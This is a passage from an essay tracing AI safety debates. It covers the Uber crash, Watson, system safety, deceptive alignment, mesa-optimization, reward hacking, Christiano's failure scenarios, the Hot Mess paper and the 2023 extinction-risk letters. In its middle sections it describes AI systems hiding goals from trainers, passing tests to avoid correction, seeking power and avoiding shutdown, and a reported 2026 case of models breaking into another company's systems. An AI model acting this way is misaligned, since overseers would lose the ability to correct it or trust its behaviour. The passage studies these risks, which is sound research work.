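Other accounts contradict much of this. ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017) reports that the tool was supposed to analyze existing records of lung cancer and leukemia patients. The project had also ended by February 2017, so the 2018 drug can't have exposed a flaw in it, and the example must concern another version of Watson. A likely candidate is Watson for Oncology, a separate product built mainly on treatment guidelines and the expertise of doctors at another hospital.

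Watson for Oncology did have problems. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a review of research on such tools, found 26 studies of Watson. Its agreement with hospital doctors in those studies ranged from 23.2% to 95.83%, and was generally lower for older patients, advanced disease and hospitals with limited access to the recommended treatments. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* suggests that updates were slow because people had to enter the new literature and cases, a simpler reason than the one Raji and Dobbe gave.

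Most of the evidence about M. D. Anderson concerns management. The partnership began in 2012, and Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project* reports that a university audit found the center had mishandled procurement and contracts. The center spent $62.1 million, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017). Raji and Dobbe cited the audit as evidence that the tool fell short medically, but Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold* states that the auditors did not evaluate how well it worked. IBM called the pilot a success. M. D. Anderson was not using the tool in its clinics, so the project is known to have lost money but not to have harmed patients.

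The auditors' finding that the project had bypassed the center's usual approval process for information technology does bear on safety. The Cancer Letter's *Is it research or run-of-the-mill IT?* (2017) reports that the project's leader, Lynda Chin, responded by describing it as donor-funded research and innovation. Many AI projects are both research and products, so a team that can choose what to call its work can also choose which checks apply.

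### Three conclusions and the tradition behind them

Raji and Dobbe drew three conclusions from these cases. Researchers should study errors in engineering practice, such as integration and maintenance, as well as flaws in theory. They should test their lists of safety problems against real cases instead of reasoning only from models of how a system might fail. They should also ask what everyone affected by a system needs, because a system can do what its designer intended and still harm people.

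The crashes best support the conclusion about engineering practice. Uber removed the Volvo's emergency braking while trying to make two sets of radar work together, and none of the 2016 problems would lead a researcher to examine that decision. The advice to reason from real cases is also sound, but Raji and Dobbe's mistakes show that case studies need the same care as experiments. Their point about affected people applies in Tempe, where pedestrians had no say in whether Uber tested on their streets. Arizona did not require companies to apply for approval on safety grounds.

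Much of this thinking comes from system safety, a branch of engineering developed for aircraft, missiles and other dangerous machines. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer and a leading figure in the field, argues that safety belongs to a whole system, including its operators, managers and regulators, and that a system can be dangerous even when every part works as specified. For example, Uber's driving system reported no sensor or system failures on the trip that ended in the Tempe crash.

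An engineer using this approach starts with a loss to prevent, such as a pedestrian's death, and works backward to the conditions that could lead to it, such as an operator who has stopped watching the road. The engineer then asks who is responsible for correcting each condition and how they would find out about it. Uber's supervisors had the authority to discipline operators and cameras to monitor them, but the arrangement failed because the supervisors seldom looked at the recordings. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Dobbe applied Leveson's work to AI and set out seven lessons. Dobbe argued that no choice about the model or algorithm alone can make a system safe, and that engineers also have to analyze the setting and institutions in which people will use it.

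The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. His theory of normal accidents, published in 1984, holds that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system interact in ways that operators can't follow, and tight coupling lets trouble in one part spread before anyone can stop it. Spreading out control loosens the coupling but adds complexity, and centralizing control does the reverse. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) applied the theory to AI.

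Other researchers pointed to organizations that had run hazardous systems for long periods without a major accident. These organizations let frontline staff make decisions but gave them common goals and constant training, often in simulators. They also limited learning by trial and error, a limit that machine learning engineers would find difficult to adopt.

Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt to reconcile the two theories by considering how organizations change over time. In what is called practical drift, a good safety record encourages people to take shortcuts, and daily practice slowly departs from written procedure. The drift may cause no harm until an unusual event requires everyone to follow the procedure again and they no longer can.

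Drift explains Tempe better than normal accident theory does. An operator who looked up would have understood immediately that a person was crossing the lit road. Uber's written rules banned phones and required operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot over the brake. In less than a year, the few recordings that managers checked had shown 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber fired half of them and retrained the others, but still rarely checked the recordings.

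Normal accident theory is more useful as a warning about remedies, because a new safety device is also another part that can fail. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings, which added to the operators' confusion. Williams and Yampolskiy think that software that explains an AI system's errors could confuse operators too, and that a bare warning of a malfunction may be better than a wrong explanation. Several defenses in the 2016 paper add parts, most obviously the second agent that searches for flaws in the first agent's reward.

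### Replies from technical researchers

Technical researchers had already begun to look beyond the model when Raji and Dobbe's paper appeared online. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 list by Hendrycks and colleagues, gave monitoring its own heading, which covers tools that detect unusual inputs, show when a model is unsure or reveal functions that someone has hidden in it. The list also included systemic safety, which means using machine learning to strengthen the settings where people deploy AI, for example by defending computer networks or helping institutions make better decisions.

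This wider agenda only partly answers the objection. It mostly offers organizations better tools, but Uber already had a tool for watching its operators and rarely used it. Still, technology can sometimes make up for weak management. After the crash, Uber installed a camera system that sounds a chime when an operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. The system doesn't depend on anyone remembering to check the recordings, though a supervisor still has to act on the reports.

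In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh considered a related complaint, that safety research is mainly about human extinction. They systematically reviewed the field's literature, most of it peer-reviewed, and found a large body of work on immediate, practical problems with existing systems, such as making models resistant to manipulated inputs and interpreting how they work. They describe AI safety as an extension of older engineering work on safe technology.

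Their review is good evidence that the field studies ordinary failures. But because they preferred peer-reviewed work, it probably underrepresents arguments about extinction, which often appear in books, on forums and in company reports. The review also does little to answer Raji and Dobbe's objection, because a paper on manipulated inputs may be about a present-day model and still leave out the company that deploys it.

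A better reply is that organizations do cause accidents, and may cause small and large ones in the same way. A company that doesn't assess risks or check whether staff follow its rules is more likely to have minor failures and, if its systems are powerful enough, catastrophic ones. Organizational lapses also contributed to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into another company's systems during a test. If this is right, Raji and Dobbe's objection extends the claim that small and large accidents share causes, because some of the shared causes are in organizations rather than models.

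The best-supported cause of this kind is automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The NTSB cites studies that found it in air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are also worse at noticing failures when they are rare, so their supervision can weaken as a system improves.

Suppose a test car needs its operator to intervene once every 10 miles. On Uber's 11.2-mile route, the operator would have something to do on almost every lap. If engineers improve the car until it needs help once every 10,000 miles, the operator will go about 890 laps between interventions. Suppose the operator catches 99% of failures in the first car but only half in the second. Over 10,000 miles, the operator would miss 10 of the first car's 1,000 failures and have an even chance of missing the second car's one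 failure. The second car is much safer if all failures are equally harmful, but it is more dangerous if its rare failure is more than 20 times as harmful as the common ones. That can be the case when people trust a more capable system with more important work.

Organizational remedies may carry over less well than organizational causes do. Uber went back to two operators per car, which helps because either operator can recognize a person in the road and the brake pedal works whatever the software is doing. A second supervisor would help much less with a system whose mistakes people can't recognize, or one that acts to prevent them from intervening.

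## From 2019: the objection that advanced systems fail in new ways

Raji and Dobbe thought "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" left out much of how present systems fail. Some researchers who worried about far more capable machines also had doubts about the paper, because they expected the worst failures to depend on abilities that the systems of 2016 lacked, such as understanding their own training and planning around it. If so, engineers could eliminate every small accident on the paper's 2016 list and still learn little about the large ones.

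### Why good behavior may prove little

Bostrom's treacherous turn, described in *Superintelligence*, is an early version of this argument. He tells a story in which driverless trucks occasionally crash and a military drone fires at civilians. Engineers build smarter systems, which have fewer accidents, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then tests a much more general machine in isolation. It too behaves better as it becomes more intelligent, so the researchers let it out, with disastrous results. Bostrom explains that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous".

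The machine in this story may have been hiding its aims, but the failure doesn't require that. The machine that turns its sponsor into a grinning idiot could be helpful at first because it had not yet thought of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Nobody sees a small version of this failure beforehand, because a weaker machine can't fail that way. Bostrom also suggested that a machine might malfunction on purpose, in some reassuring way, so that the engineers who investigate trust their next design too much.

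Some invented numbers show how much concealment matters. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that a new system is dangerous, and that a safe system always passes their test. If a dangerous system would fail the test half the time, ten passes in a row lower that chance to about 1 in 9,000. If a dangerous system recognizes the test and always passes, the chance stays at 10% however many times they run it.

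The argument is uncomfortable because a system's good behavior is hardly evidence against it. In *Minds and Machines*, the legal scholar John Danaher (2015) compared Bostrom's reasoning to that of sceptical theists, who hold that God may permit evil for reasons people can't see. But the argument applies best to a machine that already deceives well. Unless machines gain that skill all at once, some earlier systems will probably try to hide things and get caught, and engineers could learn from those attempts.

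### Goals that nobody chose

Bostrom's machine has a badly chosen goal. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) explained in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* how a machine might acquire a bad goal even if its designers chose the right one.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is for from what it aims at, if it aims at anything. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a design that would, but the cap doesn't search for anything. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training algorithms are optimizers because they search for neural network settings that earn a high score. The resulting network might also be an optimizer, which they call a mesa-optimizer. Its objective would be whatever happened to work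 well in training.

In their example, an agent earns reward for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. It may learn to head for doors or for red things. If it learned to head for red things and is then put in a maze with a blue door and some red objects, it will navigate skillfully to a red object instead of the door.

This can happen even when the reward is correct, as it was in the maze. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earned the same score every time in training, so the scores didn't favor either goal. Adding mazes with blue doors would help, but the designers would have to think of every such coincidence. Hubinger and colleagues call the match between the reward and what people want "outer alignment", and the match between the learned goal and the reward "inner alignment". Fixing a faulty reward improves only outer alignment.

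Hubinger and colleagues also gave reasons why training might favor the wrong goal. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but people mostly care about things like food, company and avoiding pain, and some choose not to have children. A child who cared only about spreading genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing 20 years later, which takes much longer than simply disliking pain. Training might likewise give a neural network a goal that is simple and easy to compute. They offered evolution only as an analogy, and it can't show how often training would produce such goals.

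The maze failure still fits the 2016 list, as a case of distributional shift, and researchers can study it on a small scale. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an experiment in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key for each. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent kept collecting them long after it had enough. Learned goals can therefore cause small accidents, but improving an agent's abilities may not make those accidents rarer, since an agent that gets better at mazes will only reach the red object sooner.

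Hubinger and colleagues also had a reason to think that narrow systems would show less of the problem. Suppose training can spend a total effort P on N different situations, each needing its own strategy. It could instead spend f(x) of that effort on building a system that can search for itself, contributing x in whatever situation it meets. Each situation then gets:

(P − f(x))/N + x

Say P is 1,000, and building a search system that adds 10 to each situation uses up 500 of it. With 10 situations, each gets 100 without the search and 60 with it, so fixed habits work better. With 1,000 situations, each gets 1 without the search and 10.5 with it. This is a toy model, as the paper acknowledges, but it suggests that a boat-race agent has little need to plan toward goals of its own, while a general assistant might need to.

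### When hiding a goal pays

A learned goal becomes much harder to detect if the system has reason to hide it. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. In their example, a robot on a small grid earns reward for reaching corner A, but its learned goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will make five trips, and its designers can correct it only after the first or second. If it goes to B on the first trip, they change its goal, and it reaches B only once. It can reach B three times by going to A on the first two trips.

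The reward in this example is correct, and the robot gets as much of it as possible during training. The designers can't fix the problem by giving more reward for going to A. The robot's record is perfect at the end of training, even though it is about to stop doing what they want.

The paper lists three conditions for deceptive alignment. The system must have a goal that extends beyond its next correction, because otherwise it has nothing to protect. It must know that training is selecting it for an objective, and have some idea what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of correction to end. Hubinger and colleagues were certain that the systems of 2019 did not contain dangerous mesa-optimizers, and they thought that producing even a harmless one would require an artificial setup.

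The small accidents known in 2019 therefore provided almost no evidence about deceptive alignment. Later work partly filled the gap. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models to behave well during training and badly when shown a later date. In the largest models, the bad behavior often survived safety training. Ordinary correction can therefore fail to remove such behavior, but because the researchers trained it in deliberately, the experiment doesn't show that training would produce it by accident.

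### Christiano's two scenarios

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), came to expect both familiar and unfamiliar failures. "What failure looks like" (2019) describes two ways that people could lose control of the future, and only one of them extends the accidents in the 2016 paper.

In the first scenario, society gets better at pursuing what it can measure. A police force might use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safe. At first the easiest way may be to prevent crime, but eventually the system hides the force's failures and suppresses the complaints. Companies pursue profit by manipulating customers, and legislatures pass laws that only seem to address problems. People notice some of this and choose better measures. But as the systems grow too complicated to understand, people need AI to repair them too, and that AI also pursues something easy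 to measure. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals. People also get richer for a while, so they may never all agree that something has gone wrong.

This is the same kind of failure as the robot that wastes bleach, but it affects a whole civilization, so it supports the claim that a faulty reward can cause large failures as well as small ones. It also shows how one remedy, correcting the reward after seeing the failure, might stop working. Someone who has seen the boat going in circles can change the reward because it is easy to tell whether a boat is racing. Nobody could fix the police force's measure that way if the only information about crime came from the system.

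The second scenario involves systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that wanted influence would perform well in order to get it. Many different goals would give a system reason to seek influence, while few would match what its designers intended. But training changes a system gradually, so it might learn roughly the right goal before it was sophisticated enough to scheme. Christiano said he did not know how often influence-seekers would appear, but thought it "very plausible" that they would by default.

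At first, these systems would be useful and look harmless. Now and then one would fail badly. For example, an automated company might take its customers' money and disappear. Once society depended on so many of these systems that it couldn't recover if they failed together, a war or natural disaster might set off a chain of failures. An ordinary industrial accident ends, however bad it is, but after this chain of failures people would still face powerful systems they couldn't get rid of.

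Christiano wrote that "there isn't a clean line" between a system whose proxy has broken down completely and one that was never pursuing the proxy. An investigator looking at the company that took the money might not be able to tell which had happened. Small failures could therefore be early examples of either scenario, and the right response depends on which one they are.

He also pointed out that if engineers are good at fixing small failures, there may be no medium-sized ones to alarm people before a catastrophe. The break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026 was arguably a medium-sized one. Small failures are still worth fixing, but accidents could become less frequent because repairs have improved, even if the larger danger has not shrunk.

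Christiano still thought that people could learn from failures. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he answered Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, who expected advanced AI to kill everyone by default. Christiano agreed that people would have to get alignment right on the first try that really mattered, but rejected the idea that they could learn nothing from experiments and failures before then. Similarly, a surgeon's first operation on a living patient has to succeed, but training beforehand still helps.

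Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares have since stressed a different difficulty, which is that a warning doesn't help people who don't know what to do about it. They argue this in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, part of the online material for their book. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they compare AI researchers to alchemists who watch one another go mad without realizing that mercury is the cause. Doctors eventually identified mercury as a poison by studying the people it harmed, so the comparison supports more research as much as it supports despair, though it is most worrying if the first large accident leaves nobody to study it.

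### A chain from cheating to concealment

Ngo and colleagues tried to connect everyday reward hacking to these larger fears step by step. They assumed that developers would build very capable AI much as they built the chatbots of 2022, by training a model on a lot of data and then rewarding it for responses that people approve of. One of their examples is a system rewarded for making money on the stock market. The table follows that example through the rest of their argument.

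| Step | What the trading system might do | What would have to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Make money by illegally manipulating prices | The reward counts profit regardless of how the system earns it |
| Reward hacking with situational awareness | Manipulate prices only when its supervisors won't notice | It understands how people train and check it, and uses that knowledge |
| A misaligned goal | Try to make money in other jobs too | It plans toward a goal, and the goal extends beyond its training tasks |
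| Power-seeking | Gather resources and avoid shutdown | The goal covers enough time and scale to make power useful |
| Deceptive alignment | Trade honestly in training so that people trust it and leave its goal alone | It cares about what happens after training, and can tell when training is over |

The boat race and Krakovna's list are very good evidence for the first step. On situational awareness, Ngo and colleagues reported that a 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about topics such as its own architecture and training. That is evidence of knowledge, though a model might never use it to cheat. They also cited simulated organisms that evolved to recognize when a researcher was testing them. The organisms stopped an unwanted behavior during the test and resumed it afterward, which shows that selection can produce this pattern without any planning.

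The third step is less certain. Ngo and colleagues claimed only that future models would plan toward goals of their own much more than existing ones, not that existing ones already did. Their best example of a goal extending beyond training was harmless. OpenAI's InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in English and also followed them in French. Generalizing this broadly makes a system useful, but it would also make a bad goal dangerous.

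How much power a system has reason to seek depends on how broad its goal is. A robot whose only goal is to fetch a coffee has reason to stay switched on until the coffee arrives, but not to take over a power station. Ngo and colleagues cite a theorem that, in many environments, the best strategies for randomly chosen rewards tend to lead toward positions of power, meaning positions that are valuable for many different goals. But developers don't choose rewards at random, so the theorem doesn't show how often real training would lead to power-seeking.

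For the final step, they showed that GPT-4 could tell with 100% accuracy whether news articles could have been in its original training data. A system would need a similar ability to notice that it was no longer in training. They said they had not tested whether GPT-4 could tell training from real use.

Each step in the chain adds a condition, so someone can accept the beginning and doubt the end. But the steps are contributing causes, and some have alternatives. Ngo and colleagues gave three ways that a system could learn a misaligned goal. Rewards might be wrong in the same way across many tasks. The system might come to care about the reward signal itself. Or it might learn a goal that happened to go along with reward, as collecting keys did. Only the first requires a faulty reward, so preventing reward hacking would make the chain less likely but wouldn't rule it out.

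The paper also proposed that learning a small failure could make a large one more likely in the same system, a link the 2016 paper had not made. A system that gets reward by reasoning about its supervisors' blind spots may become more inclined to reason that way, and so develop the goal of controlling the reward. Researchers began to test this idea in language models in 2024.

If this is true, the usual response to small failures could backfire. Supervisors who punish every trick they catch may teach the system to be honest, or they may teach it which tricks go unnoticed. Recorded incidents would fall in either case. Ngo and colleagues acknowledged that many of their concepts were still abstract and informal, and called for experiments to test them.

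### Consistent and inconsistent errors

All these arguments assume that an advanced system would pursue a wrong goal steadily. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models fail in this way or are erratic. The work came from a research program at Anthropic.

The researchers split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. Suppose a room is at 20 degrees, and one thermometer always reads 24 while another reads 16 half the time and 24 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 16, but the first thermometer's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error, so the first thermometer scores 0 and the second scores 1. A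 machine with a fixed but wrong goal should resemble the first thermometer.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and models from the Chinese Qwen3 family. Much stronger models have since been released. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing real software, and answering questions about how an AI should behave in situations such as being threatened with disconnection. They usually ran each task at least 30 times.

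Errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent ones on the hardest, though that trend was noisy.

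In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. They concluded that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. The agent in the red-door maze had roughly the opposite problem, since it could navigate well but had the wrong target.

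From these results they predicted that severe AI failures would look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They reasoned that a language model has to learn to pursue a goal, and that random errors build up over a long task unless something corrects them. Averaging several attempts made o4-mini's answers more consistent, but an operator can't average several attempts at running a reactor.

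If they are right, small accidents are more informative than Bostrom feared. Erratic systems would fail often and visibly before they failed catastrophically, and engineers already know a good deal about backups and safety margins. The large exception is when developers reward the wrong thing. The researchers thought the targets in their own tasks were essentially correct. With a faulty reward, they expected bias to dominate the errors as models improved, because a capable model would reliably do what the reward encouraged. They therefore wanted more attention to reward hacking, which was also a main concern of the 2016 paper.

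### Whether erratic errors are reassuring

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, LessWrong, 2026) makes the main criticism of this prediction, which is that the score measures what kind of errors remain, not how capable or dangerous the system is. If the true temperature is 20, a thermometer that reads 19.9 half the time and 20.1 the other half is excellent, but all of its error is variance, so its incoherence is 1. Similarly, a superintelligence could make only a few random errors and still pursue a terrible goal very competently.

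RobertM added that a deceptive system would look friendly while researchers were measuring it. Hubinger's robot makes no errors in training, so researchers could learn nothing about its plans for corner B from its training score.

One of the researchers replied in the comments that the blog post had been sloppy in places and that they had revised it. But the researcher defended the prediction, arguing that a deceptive system would consistently bring about the wrong outcome, which counts as bias. That is true of the system's behavior once it stops pretending, but the argument doesn't help if every measurement comes from before then.

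David Johnston, another commenter, gave a better reason to take the results seriously. If models generally became competent before they acquired the right goals, their mistakes in unfamiliar situations should be consistent, like those of an agent that always runs to the red object. Erratic mistakes are some evidence against this. Johnston thought the paper offered "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI would be confused rather than scheming. Even that inference needs care, because varied behavior can serve a goal, as when a good poker player bluffs unpredictably in order to win.

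*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests a further possible explanation for the link between long reasoning and erratic errors. A short argument can make only a few answers to a question seem plausible, whereas a long one can make many seem so. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whatever model was answering. The comparison of attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out. Researchers could test whether errors still become more erratic on tasks where long reasoning leads to only one plausible wrong answer.

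## 2023 to 2026: the dispute over attention and regulation

In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson told an audience in Texas that researchers in AI ethics and AI safety "despise each other". According to Häggström's *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), Aaronson had thought only months earlier that the two fields were more or less the same. A couple of weeks after the talk, OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public. By spring 2023 the two groups were giving governments conflicting advice in open letters and newspapers.

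### Two open letters and their critics

The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the open letter of 2015, published another in late March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories refused. During the pause, developers and outside experts were to write shared safety rules. By early May the letter had more than 27,000 signatures, including those of Musk, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning. Bart Selman signed too, although he had said in 2015 that an AI takeover was not a big worry. Krakovna also signed, despite her earlier complaint about alarmist coverage.

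The letter listed near-term and long-term fears together, from propaganda and lost jobs to nonhuman minds that might replace people. Its first footnote cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* alongside "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues about the harms of ever larger language models. They called such models "stochastic parrots" because they thought the models strung words together by probability, without understanding.

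Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected to the letter within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic images and text, which they had proposed themselves, but thought that fearmongering about "powerful digital minds" overshadowed these. They said the letter ignored harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their products do.

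Gebru and colleagues went too far in saying that the letter addressed none of the present harms, since it warned of propaganda and called for companies to be liable for damage. But it did not mention the workers or the data. They also disagreed with the letter about who causes the harm. It described laboratories caught in an "out-of-control race", whereas Gebru and colleagues saw decisions that companies made for profit and that regulators could change. Raji and Dobbe had similarly argued that blaming the software for an accident can hide the choices of the company behind it.

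A much shorter statement followed on May 30. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives the full text, a single sentence calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both pioneers of the field, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The press release added that the harms people were already experiencing also needed attention.

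The statement was so short that people could sign it for quite different reasons, and it did not explain how extinction might happen. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had taken nearly the opposite approach, describing particular failures and avoiding extreme scenarios. Amodei, who had co-written the paper, was head of Anthropic by the time he signed the statement.

The next day, fast.ai published a reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), which questioned whether the signatories believed what they had signed. It argued that if they thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies among them should close their data centers at once. That is a fair challenge to the executives, but it has less force against someone who expects the danger in ten or twenty years. Ryan Calo, who had written with Crawford in 2016, answered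 that if AI threatened humanity, it did so by speeding up trends such as growing inequality.

In June a Nature editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, sided with the critics. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build one, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also complained that such talk let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. The first objection applies poorly to the pause letter, whose signatories had asked for new regulators, audits and liability. It applies better if companies sign such letters to look responsible and then resist the laws that follow.

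### The burden of proof

Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Matthew Connelly, its current director, replied to Nature. Price, who had signed the pause letter, and Connelly made their case in July in *Nature and the Machines* (2023), and Nature printed their letter, *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well* (2023), in October.

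They thought it absurd to assume people can't worry about two things at once, especially two connected things. If addictive apps are making a mental health crisis worse, for example, society will find every other threat harder to deal with. Their main argument came from risk management, which holds that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. In 1986 engineers warned that cold weather could destroy the space shuttle Challenger. Managers overruled them, and seven people died.

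They suggested commercial aviation as a crude standard for AI. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, so the chance of an accident is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight. They thought the acceptable risk of human extinction should be no higher than that. Nobody had shown that the risk from AI was so low, and they thought Nature's editors could not possibly have the expertise to show it.

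This argument shifts the burden of proof to those who dismiss the danger, but it doesn't establish how much money to spend on the danger or which laws would reduce it. People could also use it to block almost any new technology that someone can imagine ending the world. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) accepted that this worry was reasonable, but answered that decision makers have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are "very far from tiny".

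Price was less convincing about Nature's complaint that talk of doom helps technology firms. He treated this as an attack on scientists' motives, which good procedures should mostly filter out. But a warning can help a company avoid regulation even if the scientist who gives it is sincere.

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, proposed separating the question of how likely and how harmful a risk is from the political question of who gains when people discuss it and whose concerns they neglect. For the first question, they recommended the chart that companies use to rank hazards by likelihood and impact. They tentatively placed runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and discrimination by software at extremely high likelihood and lower impact. They thought governments could plan for short-term and long-term risks together, as a chemical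 company does when it discusses a possible spill next month and the decline of its industry in the same meeting.

They doubted that every critic would accept this, because some see the choice of what goes on the chart as political in itself. Bender had said that people who warn of extinction are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. The chart also lists each risk separately, so it can't show whether two risks have a common cause that a single repair would remove, which matters to engineers.

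### Testing the distraction claim

The distraction argument, which Crawford made in 2016, is a causal claim that present harms would get more attention, money or political effort without the talk of extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the steps in one version, in which such talk creates hype and investment that crowd out everything else. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear. Even if the fear did bring in investment, this would not necessarily stop anyone from addressing present harms.

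Häggström pointed out that attention to extinction could either reduce or increase coverage of present harms. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month about the dangers of AI, 10 about extinction and 90 about present harms. If the total is fixed, 20 more articles about extinction mean 20 fewer about present harms. But if the new fear persuades editors that AI matters and they double their coverage, they can print 60 articles about extinction and 140 about present harms.

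Häggström cited two early attempts to find out whether attention to AI safety reduces or increases attention to AI ethics. Grunewald followed several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics after the letters of spring 2023 and found that they rose substantially that year, though they might have risen anyway because of GPT-4. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had encountered AI safety concerns beforehand gave more support to work on AI ethics problems.

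The largest test was Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. A control group saw no headlines. Everyone else saw five headlines with short introductions, all about existential risks, all about immediate risks or all about benefits. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

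Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter. Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The next table shows how the same headlines affected views of immediate harms, the subject of the distraction claim.

| Question about immediate harms | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
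|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How likely are they? | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How much would they matter? | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Distraction would appear as negative numbers in the table, and the only one is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment. That fall narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The only result in the table that remained significant after the correction was the rise of 0.18. The published figures for the third and largest experiment imply that the true effect on how much people thought immediate harms would matter was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, so a fall as large as the earlier one is unlikely. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

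This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias or lost jobs, at least for a few minutes. It doesn't show what years of such coverage would do. The main questions also let people raise their ratings of every risk at once, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget or a legislature with time for one AI bill has to choose between risks.

The critics had mostly been concerned with institutions of this kind. In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Bender complained that AI companies' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". A survey of the public can't refute that claim. To test it, researchers would need records of grants, hearings and regulators' staff, and some way to estimate what these would have been without the warnings. In September 2026, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) still described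 the question as contested and noted that Hoes and Gilardi's results don't settle the questions about funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

Experts have not all moved to one side of the dispute. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 specialists chose the three risks, out of 24, that most concerned them over the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralization of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the most popular choices were far from a consensus.

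Some campaigners have also decided that talking about extinction doesn't serve their purposes. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of them work for advocacy groups, so they have practical experience of the problem but also a stake in the answer.

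### Harms that add up

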